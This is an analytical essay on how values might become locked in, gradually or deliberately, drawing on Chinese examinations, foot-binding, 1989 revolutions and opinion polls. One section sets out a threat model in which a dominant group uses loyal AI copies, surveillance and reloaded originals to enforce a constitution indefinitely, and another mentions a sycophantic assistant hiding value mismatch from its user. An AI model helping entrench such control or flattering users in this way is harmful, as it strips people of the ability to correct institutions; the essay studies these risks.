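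The Chinese court had planned to phase out the civil service examinations over about ten years, but in 1905 a group of senior officials asked it to abolish them at once. They argued that families wouldn't send their sons to modern schools while the examinations still led to office.

Each emperor chose to keep the examinations, but none decided that they should last 1,300 years. The case fits gradual lock-in because no single moment settled the outcome, though it fits less well in that many emperors did want loyal officials who thought alike.

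Minxin Pei (2024) thinks Huang's book has greatly advanced our understanding of why Chinese autocracy lasted. Huang's critics mostly object that he explains too much with one institution, the examinations. The Taipei Times (2024) found the book's account of China's past ambitious, "if sometimes overly so". Dynasties collapsed repeatedly while the examinations continued, so the examinations didn't make rulers secure. Their effect is also hard to separate from that of Confucian teaching in the home or of an emperor's army.

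The economists Ying Bai and Ruixue Jia tested part of the argument in 2016. The Chinese government had set a quota for how many candidates from each prefecture could pass the entry-level civil service exam. After the exams were abolished, men from prefectures with higher quotas per head were more likely to join revolutionary groups, and those prefectures had more uprisings in 1911, when the empire fell. This suggests that the hope of office had kept ambitious men loyal.

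China's civil service examinations ended because the country had lost a war to Japan in 1895 and foreign armies had occupied Beijing in 1900. Reformers could point to rivals who trained their officials and engineers differently and were winning. It is not obvious what would have ended the system without those rivals.

### Foot-binding

Another Chinese custom lasted almost as long, and no ruler kept it going. Mothers bent the toes of girls aged about six to eight under the sole and bandaged the foot tightly for years to keep it a few inches long. It was extremely painful, and some girls died of it. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, traces the practice from palace dancers around the tenth century to the upper classes and then to much of the population. The Manchu rulers tried to ban it in 1665, with harsh penalties, and again in 1847. Both bans failed. Yet in Tinghsien,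 a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. (These must be figures for successive groups of girls, because the feet of women already bound did not recover.)

Mackie explains foot-binding as a convention of the marriage market. Parents believed that no respectable family would accept a daughter-in-law with natural feet. A mother who hated the custom still bound her daughter's feet, because the girl would not have found a husband unless other families stopped too.

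Mackie shows how with a diagram from the economist Thomas Schelling, which the table illustrates with invented numbers. The value of each choice depends on how many other families have already stopped footbinding.

| Other families with natural feet | Value of binding | Value of natural feet | Binding, after a campaign | Natural feet, after a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −4 | −1 | −3 |
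| 20% | 0.4 | −1.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 33% | 0.7 | 0 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 2 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Before any campaign against footbinding, each family does better by binding until 40 per cent of families have stopped, and after that each does better by stopping. A third of the families could still agree to stop together without being worse off than when everybody bound. If they do, and reformers then persuade people that bound feet are slightly worse than they thought and natural feet slightly better, the tipping point falls from 40 to 20 per cent. The third who stopped are now more than enough to pass it, so everyone else follows.

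In 1874 missionaries in China founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. A Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The campaigners also told people that the rest of the world did not bind feet. Mackie thinks this mattered because families were in what he calls a belief trap, unable to revise a belief about marriage or health because testing it on their own daughter was too risky. In a later chapter, Mackie reports that villages in Senegal, without knowing of his article, had reinvented the pledge as a way to end female genital cutting.

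Other changes may have helped end footbinding. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, who drew on interviews with elderly village women, argue that binding kept young girls sitting still at spinning and other handwork, and that it declined when factory cloth made this work worthless. Their account fits the timing of the decline, while Mackie's better explains its speed. Either way, a practice that had outlasted several dynasties ended within about a generation, even though most of the parents who stopped binding their daughters' feet had grown up with the practice.

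### Eastern Europe and hidden opinions

A political order can depend on people's expectations of each other in much the same way. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran asked why revolutions that seem inevitable afterwards surprise almost everyone when they happen. For example, the CIA judged in a study that the Shah of Iran was very secure sixteen months before he fell. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who would replace him, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that the Shah could be toppled.

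Kuran explains this by preference falsification, in which people publicly support a government that they would reject in a secret ballot. In his model, nobody expects their own voice to change the government, so each person weighs the social gains and losses of supporting either side against the discomfort of misrepresenting their views. As the opposition seems to grow, the social penalty for speaking out falls. The people who dislike the government most change sides first, and each one who does makes it a little easier for others to follow.

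In the 1970s, the sociologist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a related process, which she called the "spiral of silence." People who think they are in the minority say less, which makes their side look even smaller. She credited Tocqueville, who had written that French believers before the Revolution dreaded isolation more than error.

Kuran presented his theory in March 1988, twenty months before the Berlin Wall opened. Only 7 per cent of West Germans in 1983 expected the division of Germany to end in the foreseeable future, and still only 23 per cent did in 1989, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) reports that about three quarters of East Germans surveyed a few months after the Wall opened said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

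The theory fits East Germany well, but not perfectly. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp points to surveys from 1990 which suggest that protesters had overestimated their chance of success. Protesters who expected to win were not simply waiting for proof that others agreed. However, they answered the surveys after they had won, which may have affected their memories. Saxonberg (1999), in *The 'Velvet Revolution' and the Limits of Rational Choice Models*, notes that Czechoslovak demonstrations took place after working hours, so neither organisers nor neighbours could tell who had stayed away. The social rewards for turning up must therefore have been weak, and the relief of no longer pretending may have mattered more.

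Preference falsification also doesn't explain why communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989. Soviet troops had crushed earlier uprisings in East Germany, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and Mikhail Gorbachev chose not to send them again. His decision removed the main reason for fear, and hidden discontent then made the collapse fast.

### Why one person can matter

How quickly hidden discontent comes out depends on details that no observer is likely to know. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting.

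If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would break a window, nobody would be willing to be second, and the riot would end with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but an onlooker would call one a mob and the other a group of law-abiding citizens with a single vandal.

The example also works in reverse. A society with one open dissenter in a hundred can look calm even though a slight change in one person's views would lead everyone to dissent openly. Surveys of what people say in public would not reveal this beforehand.

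Real people are less consistent than those in Granovetter's model. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let each person sometimes act before their threshold or fail to act after it. At the lower level of randomness they used, someone who needs to see two rioters has about a 45 per cent chance of joining when she sees one, so a single gap in the sequence of thresholds is unlikely to hold everyone back for long. They found that such randomness can make the crowd more predictable, and can start a movement in a group where no one would otherwise act first. Widely shared discontent will therefore tend to come out eventually, as long as people remain a little erratic. If everyone asked similar AI assistants whether to speak up and got the same cautious answer, some of that randomness could disappear.

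A movement can also start with people who refuse to conform whatever others do. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues put people in online groups of 20 to 30 and paid them, working in pairs, to choose the same name for a person in a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a different one. The confederates generally changed the convention if they made up at least about a quarter of the group, and failed if they were fewer. In one case, a single extra person seems to have made the difference between failure and success.

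Participants had no attachment to the name they gave up, so the figure of a quarter probably doesn't apply to views on religion or abortion. Centola and colleagues expected the critical share to vary with the setting. But the experiment shows that a majority's agreement can be much less secure than it looks, even if nobody in the majority is hiding their real views.

### American opinion on same-sex marriage

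Foot-binding and communist rule lasted partly because people went along with things they might have preferred to end. A stronger objection to the idea of gradual lock-in would be that sincere moral views can also change quickly, as they apparently did on same-sex marriage in the United States. In Gallup's polls, support for legal recognition rose from 27 per cent in 1996, when the series began, to 71 per cent in 2022 (Gallup 2026).

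New generations can't account for all of that rise. About 45 per cent of adults in 2022 were children or not yet born in 1996. Even if all of them had supported same-sex marriage while support among older people stayed at 27 per cent, the total would have reached only about 60 per cent. Many people who were already adults in 1996 must have changed their minds. Some may have held the view privately for years before telling a pollster, but probably not most.

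Support for same-sex marriage stayed at 71 per cent in 2023 and has since fallen to 69, 68 and, in May 2026, 65 per cent. The latest poll surveyed about 1,000 people and had a margin of error of four points, so the six-point fall is only just larger than chance could produce, although three declines in a row make it more credible. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that most of the change comes from Republicans, only 37 per cent of whom now support recognition. Support among Democrats and independents has hardly changed.

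This could be the start of entrenchment, with each party settling into its own view, but a few flat years are very weak evidence about the long run. American support for same-sex marriage was 42 per cent in 2004 and 40 per cent in 2009, then rose 31 points over the next thirteen years. The fall in support among Republicans, which most supporters of same-sex marriage would not have predicted, also shows that opinion can still move.

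### Whether AI would stop the forces of change

Long periods of stability have tended to end, but perhaps only because the causes of change have never stopped. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. He argues that advanced AI could end most of the forces that have kept values changing.

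**New generations.** Death has always limited how long a group's values last, because children never inherit their parents' views exactly. MacAskill thinks AI could help end ageing, and digital minds would not age. Most new beings would probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody had chosen, so people could also design their successors. MacAskill borrows the physicist Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die, and suggests that moral progress may likewise depend on new minds that haven't been trained too firmly in the old morality.

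Developers currently replace AI models every year or so, much faster than one human generation replaces another. Children who can ask an AI system about anything may also depend less on their parents' beliefs. Whether these changes produce new values depends on how much each model resembles the last, which developers decide.

**Outside competitors.** MacAskill expects a rapid advance in AI to make one country or alliance far more powerful than all others. It might then face no foreign rivals like those that discredited China's examinations. Even if there were several powers, they might stop disturbing each other if defence became much easier than attack, and each would keep its existing values and institutions.

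A commenter on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, asked whether undying institutions with conflicting values would keep fighting, so that natural selection among them continued. It seems they would, unless defence becomes easy enough to prevent this, and every past advantage for defenders, from castles to trenches, was temporary. Societies can also compete by example, without fighting. AI translation and advice could show people in closed societies how others live, the kind of exposure Mackie thought families needed to escape a belief trap.

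New technology has upset many established arrangements, and factory-made cloth may have helped to end foot-binding. MacAskill argues that such disruption must eventually slow, because a civilisation that had discovered nearly everything would have few new inventions left to make.

But he also forecasts a great deal of upheaval before then. He thinks there is more than a one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, begins within ten years, and that it could compress many inventions into years or decades. In the near term, AI would therefore unsettle values more than any earlier technology. His case for lock-in depends on what survives that period, and on whether people make the resulting order permanent before it ends.

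Shocks such as epidemics, famines, lost wars and rulers' blunders have repeatedly broken old arrangements. Better forecasting would prevent some of these, and MacAskill thinks leaders with excellent AI advice would rarely lose power by mistake. But AI could also create shocks. If every office in a country relied on one model, a hidden fault could affect them all at once. MacAskill mentions biological weapons that many people could make, and persuasive new ideologies. He worries, plausibly, that governments would respond with surveillance that then stayed in place, so a shock could also make a society more rigid.

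Dissident minorities, such as the founders of the pledge societies and the first marchers in Leipzig, had to be able to find each other and act. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could let rulers prevent rebellion altogether, either by watching everyone or by creating a population that has no wish to rebel.

In Granovetter's example, a government that could estimate everyone's threshold might need only to find the one person willing to be second and offer her a better job, rather than control all 100 people. If people's behaviour were somewhat random, it would have to do more, but still far less than a police state that has to frighten everybody.

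The same techniques could help dissidents. An AI system that people trusted could ask them privately what they would be willing to do and under what conditions, then announce a pledge only once enough families had agreed to it. In 1874 the missionaries had to recruit those families one at a time. Persuasive AI could also let a small group make its case to far more people. But anyone with enough computing power could imitate a committed minority by running thousands of AI accounts that never change their position, and people might then learn to ignore real dissidents.

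Some of MacAskill's reasons are stronger than others. A slowdown in invention or the end of ageing could happen without anybody wanting values to stay fixed, but a world without rivals or rebels would probably need someone who worked to keep it that way. For the next few decades, the reasons to expect more disruption from AI seem at least as good as the reasons to expect less. His argument is considerably stronger over thousands of years, because each disruptive force only has to stop once, as long as nothing restarts it.

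### Hanson's opposite worry

The economist Robin Hanson fears that values now change too freely. In essays on what he calls cultural drift, he describes cultures as evolving. For most of history there were thousands of separate peasant cultures, which changed slowly and whose people lived close to starvation. Cultures with harmful customs tended to shrink or disappear through famine, disease and war, and neighbours copied the more successful cultures.

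Hanson thinks this process has broken down. Much of the world now shares one elite culture, so there are fewer alternatives to select from. People are rich and mostly at peace, so a harmful custom rarely destroys the society that adopts it. Activists and fashions also change values faster than ever. He argues that without selection, most of these changes will be errors, as most genetic mutations are. His main evidence is that birth rates have fallen below replacement in more than half of the world's countries. If nothing changes, he expects small, insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, to become dominant.

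His argument depends on what counts as an error. A custom can leave people with fewer descendants and still give them better lives, and many women are glad to have fewer children than their grandmothers did. But he and the writers who worry about lock-in both think that the world's cultures are becoming more alike and that this weakens a society's ability to correct its mistakes. They disagree about whether values will then stop changing.

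Measurements over time could help to show whether values are drifting or settling. Suppose public support for some moral view typically moves by three percentage points in a decade, up or down at random. Later moves would stay the same size if values are drifting but shrink if they are settling, for example by a fifth each decade. The table shows the typical total change in each case (the standard deviation, ignoring the limits at 0 and 100 per cent).

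| Time from now | If values drift | If values are settling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 points | 3 points |
| 40 years | 6 points | 4.6 points |
| 100 years | 9.5 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 years | 30 points | 5 points |

Nobody could tell the two apart within a working lifetime by following a single question. Researchers would have to follow hundreds of questions in many countries and check whether the average size of the changes was falling.

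Testing what changes people's minds could show sooner whether values are locking in or drifting. If they are locking in, new arguments should persuade people less and less, whether the arguments are good or bad. If they are drifting, people should remain easy to persuade, but bad arguments should work about as well as good ones. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues look more like drift so far, since inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. But those experiments were mostly about policies rather than values, and most of the shifts wore off.

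A model trained on older text can hold opinion back, which Bender and colleagues saw as a danger, but it could also slow the drift that Hanson fears. It would, however, preserve whatever values were common when its developers collected the text, including any recent errors. Drift could also come before lock-in, in which case values would drift for some decades and then stay wherever they had got to.

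## How gradual lock-in differs from deliberate lock-in

A group that wanted to keep its values could, with enough power and sufficiently capable AI, try to fix them deliberately rather than wait to see whether they drifted or settled. Its plan would have to deal with accidents, rebels and changes of mind, which a gradual process would have to withstand without a plan.

### An AI-enforced constitution

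*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, lays out the clearest plan for deliberate lock-in, and MacAskill retells it in his essay for Forethought. He supposes one country, company or alliance dominates the world after the invention of artificial general intelligence and wants to keep some constitution in force indefinitely.

The group would first train an AI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It would then give the AI the power to do so. The AI might run the country itself, or the group might build all its military and police robots to obey the constitution, prevent anyone from making disloyal robots, and consult the AI in doubtful cases. The group would store copies of the AI in several places so that no single accident could destroy them all. It would also reload the original version from time to time to check the working versions, which change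 as they learn. MacAskill compares this to a US Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

Engineers can also use the copies to repair one another, by restoring any damaged copy to match the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of damage every year, and engineers make these repairs once a year. A single copy would last 100 years on average. With five copies, a majority would be damaged in the same year about once in 100,000 years, and with eleven, about once in two billion years. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, which is why the group would keep them far apart.

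Perfect storage doesn't stop an AI's values from changing as it learns, because they may be mixed up with its knowledge, as people's seem to be. An original copy reloaded after a thousand years would need a briefing on how the world had changed, and the briefing could sway its judgement. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest briefing several copies in different ways and having them discuss the case. They think an institution could more likely than not remove nearly all internal drift, but they admit they can't rule out every source of it.

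The group would also have to keep its supporters loyal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that a regime can't easily make sure its human supporters never waver, but could secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters much more easily. The regime could also afford to watch everyone else. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has, or $88,000 a year for each person watched around the clock. If the price fell sixfold every decade, the slowest historical rate that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, watching one person would cost about $400 a year after three decades. They think much lighter surveillance would probably be enough.

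They conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, and plausibly for trillions in space if it met no powerful aliens. This conclusion is about what would be feasible, not what is likely, and it depends on a reliable way to give an AI a chosen goal, which nobody has yet.

### The two kinds compared

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, caused by many agents, and without a single defining event. Gradual lock-in has the same features, and the table compares it with the AI-enforced constitution and similar schemes.

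| | Deliberate lock-in | Gradual lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A dominant country, company, alliance or ruler | Millions of users, officials, developers and firms |
| What they intend | To keep particular values or rules in force | Many separate things, such as saving time or winning customers |
| When the outcome is settled | When the enforcing AI takes control, or over a series of planned steps | Little by little, with no particular date |
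| What holds it in place | Loyal AI systems, stored originals, surveillance and force | Habit, social pressure, reliance on similar tools and a lack of challengers |
| How long it could last | Millions of years or more, if the technology works | About a thousand years in the longest historical cases that come close; beyond that, unknown |
| How visible it is | Enforcement on this scale is hard to hide, though people may not object to it | Hard to see, because each step looks ordinary |
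| Who is answerable | The people who set it up | Many people for small parts, nobody for the whole |

The two kinds may also fix different things. Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* describes value lock-in as the point when "the values that control actions" stop changing. A deliberately imposed constitution enforced by AI could control actions even if most people privately came to hate it. In a gradual process, the fixed values would usually be ones that people held, so a widespread change of mind could be enough to end the lock-in.

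### Whether values can stay fixed without enforcement

The argument that lock-in can happen gradually starts from the fact that a practice needs no enforcement if nobody challenges it. The seven-day week is over two thousand years old, and no world authority maintains it. Revolutionary France introduced a ten-day week in 1793 and the Soviet Union tried weeks of five and six days from 1929, but both governments gave up within about a dozen years. However, religious communities defended the seven-day week and helped it survive.

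Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that extreme stability would need much dedicated effort. They think values might stabilise by default under certain conditions, one of which is that AI serves every goal equally well. Otherwise, groups whose goals AI served best would outgrow the rest, and the world's values would keep shifting towards theirs.

They also argue that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. With a yearly chance of one in a thousand, it would almost certainly do so within 10,000 years. But lock-in also requires the society to stay there. If its yearly chance of leaving were also one in a thousand, it would spend about half its time in stable states, and each stay would last about a thousand years on average. For a typical stay to last a million years, the yearly chance of leaving would have to be about one in a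 million. People who disagree about gradual lock-in mostly disagree about how low that chance could get if nobody were trying to lower it.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a "trust trap" that could lower it. In their model, how often people use an assistant depends on how well it matches their values, not on how well those values suit their circumstances. If a woman's values and her assistant's both lag behind her circumstances, they still match each other, so she sees no reason to stop using it. When circumstances change steadily at the model's default speed, the equations imply that she uses the assistant 99.8 per cent of the time whether its pull on her is weak or strong, but a strong pull leaves her three times as far behind as the default pull does. A sycophantic assistant would hide even the small mismatch that remained.

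By contrast, an arrangement without error correction can drift. Having many copies of a value doesn't help by itself. If nobody restored the eleven copies in the earlier example, most of them would be damaged after about 74 years on average, which is sooner than a single copy would fail.

Neighbours who correct a child for breaking a custom help restore shared values, but they compare the child with what everyone does now, not with a stored original, so nothing stops them all from drifting together. If support for a moral view drifts at random by a tenth of a percentage point per decade, it typically changes by one point after a thousand years and 32 points after a million.

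The AI assistants in Tomašev and colleagues' model also slow changes in a user's opinions without preventing them, because an assistant's picture of its user changes as she does. Tomašev and colleagues contrast their model with an older one by Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in which each person stays partly tied to their first opinion forever and the population settles into lasting disagreement. The reloaded original in the AI-enforced constitution is much more like that fixed tie.

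Shocks are another problem for gradual lock-in. After an epidemic or a lost war, a regime can repair whatever broke, but nobody is responsible for restoring a habit. A gradual process would also have to produce similar results in many places. Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI spreads fairly uniformly, when the European Union, China and the United States regulate it differently and have very different institutions. If values became fixed in only one of these places, the others could still disrupt them.

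MacAskill has compared society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may later set. Glass cools on its own, so the image suits gradual lock-in. But *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical post on the blog Crooked Timber, calls the historical claim behind the image, "early plasticity, later rigidity", contentious. The sudden end of foot-binding doesn't fit that claim.

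The objection from drift seems right for timescales of millions of years. Gradual processes could plausibly hold values in place for centuries, and the trust trap gives some reason to think AI might extend that. For values to last much longer, something would have to keep restoring the original values, and habit and conformity don't do that.

### Lock-in escape velocity and other mixed cases

Some mechanism might come to restore society's original values whenever they change, even though nobody set out to fix them for good. Many realistic cases could begin as one kind of lock-in, gradual or deliberate, and turn into the other.

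MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity describes how a government could become locked in if its leaders use each period of security to arrange a longer one. The table starts with a ten-year period that is 90 per cent secure and counts only whole periods.

| How security develops | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Every period is ten years long and 90% secure | 0.003% | Practically zero |
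| Each period is twice as long as the last, and 90% secure | 48% | 17% |
| Periods double in length, and the risk of losing power halves each time | 81% | 81% |

In the last row, nearly all the danger comes in the first few periods. Leaders who get through those periods are probably safe permanently, even though they had secured only ten years at the start.

Leaders could take the first steps toward lock-in without thinking about permanence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that AI might speed up social change so much that leaders would need a far more stable society just to stay safe during their own lifetimes. Once they had built the necessary institutions, making society even more stable might take little extra effort. They would not need to have all the technology at the start, or even to have decided which values to keep.

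MacAskill remarks that bad forms of lock-in could come about gradually, without anyone starting with a grand plan. The whole world might commit to a few minimal moral norms, which then lead step by step to much more. He also suggests that the American founders may already have done something similar. Their Constitution has preserved recognisable versions of some of their values for more than two centuries. If the United States led the world in AI and built those values into AI-enforced institutions, the founders would have shaped the very long-run future through a technology they never imagined.

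His strangest example is the settlement of space. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims one first could keep it indefinitely. Officials might adopt a "finders keepers" rule because it is simple, or auction the systems to raise money. Either rule could determine which groups hold power for millions of years, even if the officials were thinking only about avoiding quarrels.

Many deliberate choices can also add up to an outcome that nobody chose. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill agreed with the suggestion that AI models' behaviour will probably "rub off on us" on a massive scale. Companies choose much of that behaviour. One might train its model to avoid taking sides on abortion because it fears bad publicity, and its competitors might do the same for their own reasons. Each company could defend its decision, but together these decisions could shape how hundreds of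 millions of people learn to talk about abortion, without any company having chosen that result.

Jedlička adds that some early choices could outlast the reasons for them. He uses the term "foundational imprints" for early decisions about training data, rules and governance that leave traces in later models. His examples include the political topics that some Chinese models refuse to discuss, and Elon Musk's description of the chatbot Grok as "anti-woke".

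Ordinary engineering could also supply part of the error correction that habit lacks. Careful developers keep backups, return to an earlier version when an update goes wrong, and check that a new version still behaves like the old one. They do this to keep a product working, but the same practices are the last two steps of the AI-enforced constitution. A benefits office that tested every new model against decisions from 2027 could still be applying the values of 2027 a century later. This is probably the most plausible way for a gradual process to last far longer than past customs did. The process would still end if someone changed the test, and today's developers often change their tests.

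Gradual lock-in may start without defenders and acquire them later. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of workers, service firms and entrepreneurs whose livelihoods depend on the growth of AI. They might not have meant to lock anything in when they took their jobs, but they would have good reason to resist a reversal. He thinks people who lose their work or independence could just as easily form an opposing bloc, and a conflict between the two would be unstable.

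### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a similar distinction for disasters. The decisive hypothesis is that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects through a sudden, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

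She illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made public debate almost impossible, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this is fatal, but then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents, markets crash, and people who no longer trust their governments or each other can't organise a response. Riots and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

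Accumulative risk and gradual lock-in both come from many small steps that no single actor directs. But accumulative risk, as Kasirzadeh describes it, makes a society so fragile that one shock destroys it, while gradual lock-in makes a society so stable that shocks no longer change it. If AI made institutions as fragile as she fears, gradual lock-in would be less likely, because small harms would build up to the kind of shock that ends long periods of stability.

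An unrecoverable collapse would also be a kind of lock-in, because it would greatly reduce uncertainty about civilisation's future. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, citing how fast COVID-19's effects spread from one region to the world economy. This example supports her claim that a collapse could be global more than her claim that it would be permanent, because economies recovered from the pandemic.

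Jedlička makes the same objection to her scenario as to *Gradual Disempowerment*, that people would notice and resist. This objection also applies to gradual lock-in, but less strongly. A blackout or a lost job gives people an obvious reason to act, whereas their values could slowly stop changing without anything going wrong on any particular day.

### When opinion is stable because it is right

Some opinions ought to be stable. Few people want the view that slavery is wrong to become less secure, and if moral argument leads towards better answers, successful societies should change their minds less over time. A fall in uncertainty could therefore be a sign of progress. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that the definition of lock-in doesn't distinguish between stability that reflects progress and stability that doesn't.

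One test is whether an opinion would change if a good reason against it appeared. For that to happen, somebody would have to be able to think of the reason and say it openly, and other people would have to hear it and give it weight because it was good. An opinion that meets these conditions has justified stability, even if it never changes. If any condition fails, the opinion's stability is untested.

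Passing the test doesn't make an opinion true. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found evidence that a bacterium caused many of them. The old opinion had been stable and wrong, but it was not locked in. Although most doctors resisted the new evidence at first, antibiotics were standard treatment by the mid-1990s.

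How openly people debate an opinion affects how much anyone can learn from its survival. Suppose a true opinion always survives, while a false one has a 5 per cent chance of being abandoned each year under open debate. A false opinion would then have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a century, so someone who started out undecided could be over 99 per cent confident in an opinion that had lasted that long. But if people hardly ever hear objections, so that a false opinion has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being abandoned each year, lasting a century should raise that person's confidence only from 50 to about 52 per cent. Mill made the general point in the second chapter of *On Liberty*, arguing that people can rely on a belief only if everyone has been free to try to refute it.

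The test is harder to apply to values, because people judge moral reasons by the values they already have. A slaveholder in 1700 could have heard every argument for abolition and sincerely found them all weak. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest a partial solution for AI judges that would also work for people, which is to check whether a group's verdict depends on the order in which it hears the arguments. If it does, something other than the quality of the arguments is affecting the verdict. A group that reaches the same verdict in every order could still be wrong, but its verdict would not be an accident of the order.

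Both kinds of lock-in can fail the test, in different ways. A very cautious AI-enforced institution might deliberately block objections. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, it could use simple AI systems to recognise any argument that made its judges doubt the founding principles, and keep them from encountering it again. It might even halt philosophy. In a gradual process, the argument fails to spread without anyone blocking it, because no widely used model generates it or because officials who might have noticed the problem no longer read the files.

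A deliberately designed institution could also remain open to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe one that can be changed only in a few ways its founders endorse, such as through democratic votes or moral reflection. Its AI systems could prevent a coup and still let citizens vote to rewrite the constitution. In that respect, it would be more open than a free society whose members had stopped listening to objections.

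### Whether unchosen lock-in is better or worse

One view is that gradual lock-in is worse than deliberate lock-in because nobody considers whether the result is good. People writing a constitution can debate it, consult those who will live under it and include a procedure for amending it. If they do this badly, others can blame them and perhaps bargain with them. With a gradual process, there is nobody to bargain with, and it could fix values that almost everyone would have rejected if asked.

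MacAskill does not think people should try to fix their own ideals for ever. In the February 2026 interview with Wiblin, he argued that locking in today's best guesses risks making permanent some errors that nobody can yet see. But he also describes how a deliberate choice might even seem like a duty, because people who could secure decent values and didn't would be leaving society open to a future fascist regime.

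One view is that deliberate lock-in is worse than gradual lock-in because it involves some people ruling others without end. People born under an AI-enforced constitution would have to obey rules made by people who had since died, and would face force if they refused. In a gradual lock-in, people might have poor values, but nobody would have imposed them. Some would still be free to abandon a custom if they could imagine doing so.

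The people most likely to choose lock-in are those who seek total power, and MacAskill thinks they are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. He also thinks that a dictator would never have to face an opposing argument. Gradual lock-in would arise from the habits of millions of people, most of whom are not cruel, so its results would probably be less extreme, though ordinary people have also kept up slavery and foot-binding for centuries.

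Deliberate lock-in can be a worse act than gradual lock-in without having worse results. Imposing values on everyone forever is a serious wrong, and nobody commits it when lock-in is gradual. But someone born ten thousand years later under a cruel rule suffers just as much if the rule arose by accident. What the rule is and whether she can change it matter more to her than how it arose. In those respects, a well-designed constitution with a working amendment procedure could be better than an accidental outcome, while one imposed by a dictator would almost certainly be worse.

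Lock-in can also be unchosen to different degrees. Nobody in the first farming villages could have known that agriculture would make people more accepting of hierarchy, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it probably did. Governments and AI companies today can read about gradual lock-in. If they saw good evidence that it was under way and did nothing, they would share responsibility for it, even though each had caused little of it.

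*On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), another critical post on Crooked Timber, quotes MacAskill as saying that if lock-in will happen either way, people should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory", but that it would be better to remove the risk altogether. The founders of an AI-enforced constitution could follow that advice when drafting it, but a gradual process has no comparable point at which someone chooses the values.

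## Detecting gradual lock-in and keeping values open to change

If values become fixed without anyone choosing them, people have no decision to object to. Opponents of an AI-enforced constitution could leak the draft, vote against it or take its authors to court. People worried about gradual lock-in would first have to find out whether it was happening.

### Why gradual lock-in is hard to notice

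Suppose that the spread of opinion on some moral question, measured by its standard deviation, shrinks by 1 per cent a year. It would halve in about 70 years, but people comparing one year with the next would see almost no difference. A survey of 1,000 people measures the spread with a typical error of about 2 per cent, so researchers would need two surveys nine or ten years apart to detect the fall reliably.

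Someone who noticed values becoming fixed might still find no single action to stop. Each user, developer and benefits office contributes very little, so each could truthfully say that stopping alone would change nothing. Many people might also be pleased that everyone finally agreed.

Researchers can't confirm lock-in with present measurements, because it concerns the long-run future. They can only check whether the conditions that let a society change its mind are weakening.

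### What researchers could measure

The most obvious measure is the variety of ideas people express. Qiu and colleagues measured this in WildChat conversations, and they treat a loss of variety as an early sign that is weaker than lock-in itself. A better programme would ask the public the same questions every year and record which side people take and why. It would also need samples of writing produced without AI, because otherwise a change in the models could be mistaken for a change in people. It would still miss entrenchment, which can leave the public as divided as ever, and silent dissenters like those in East Germany before 1989.

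Researchers could measure more directly how far evidence moves opinion by showing new evidence to a fresh random sample of people each year and checking whether the shifts get smaller over the decades. But people can also change their minds for bad reasons, so the researchers would need a standard for a good change of mind. *DeliberationBench* (2026) takes its standard from Deliberative Polls, in which ordinary citizens read about an issue and discuss it. Its randomised experiment tests whether a chat with an AI model changes people's views in the same way as those polls did.

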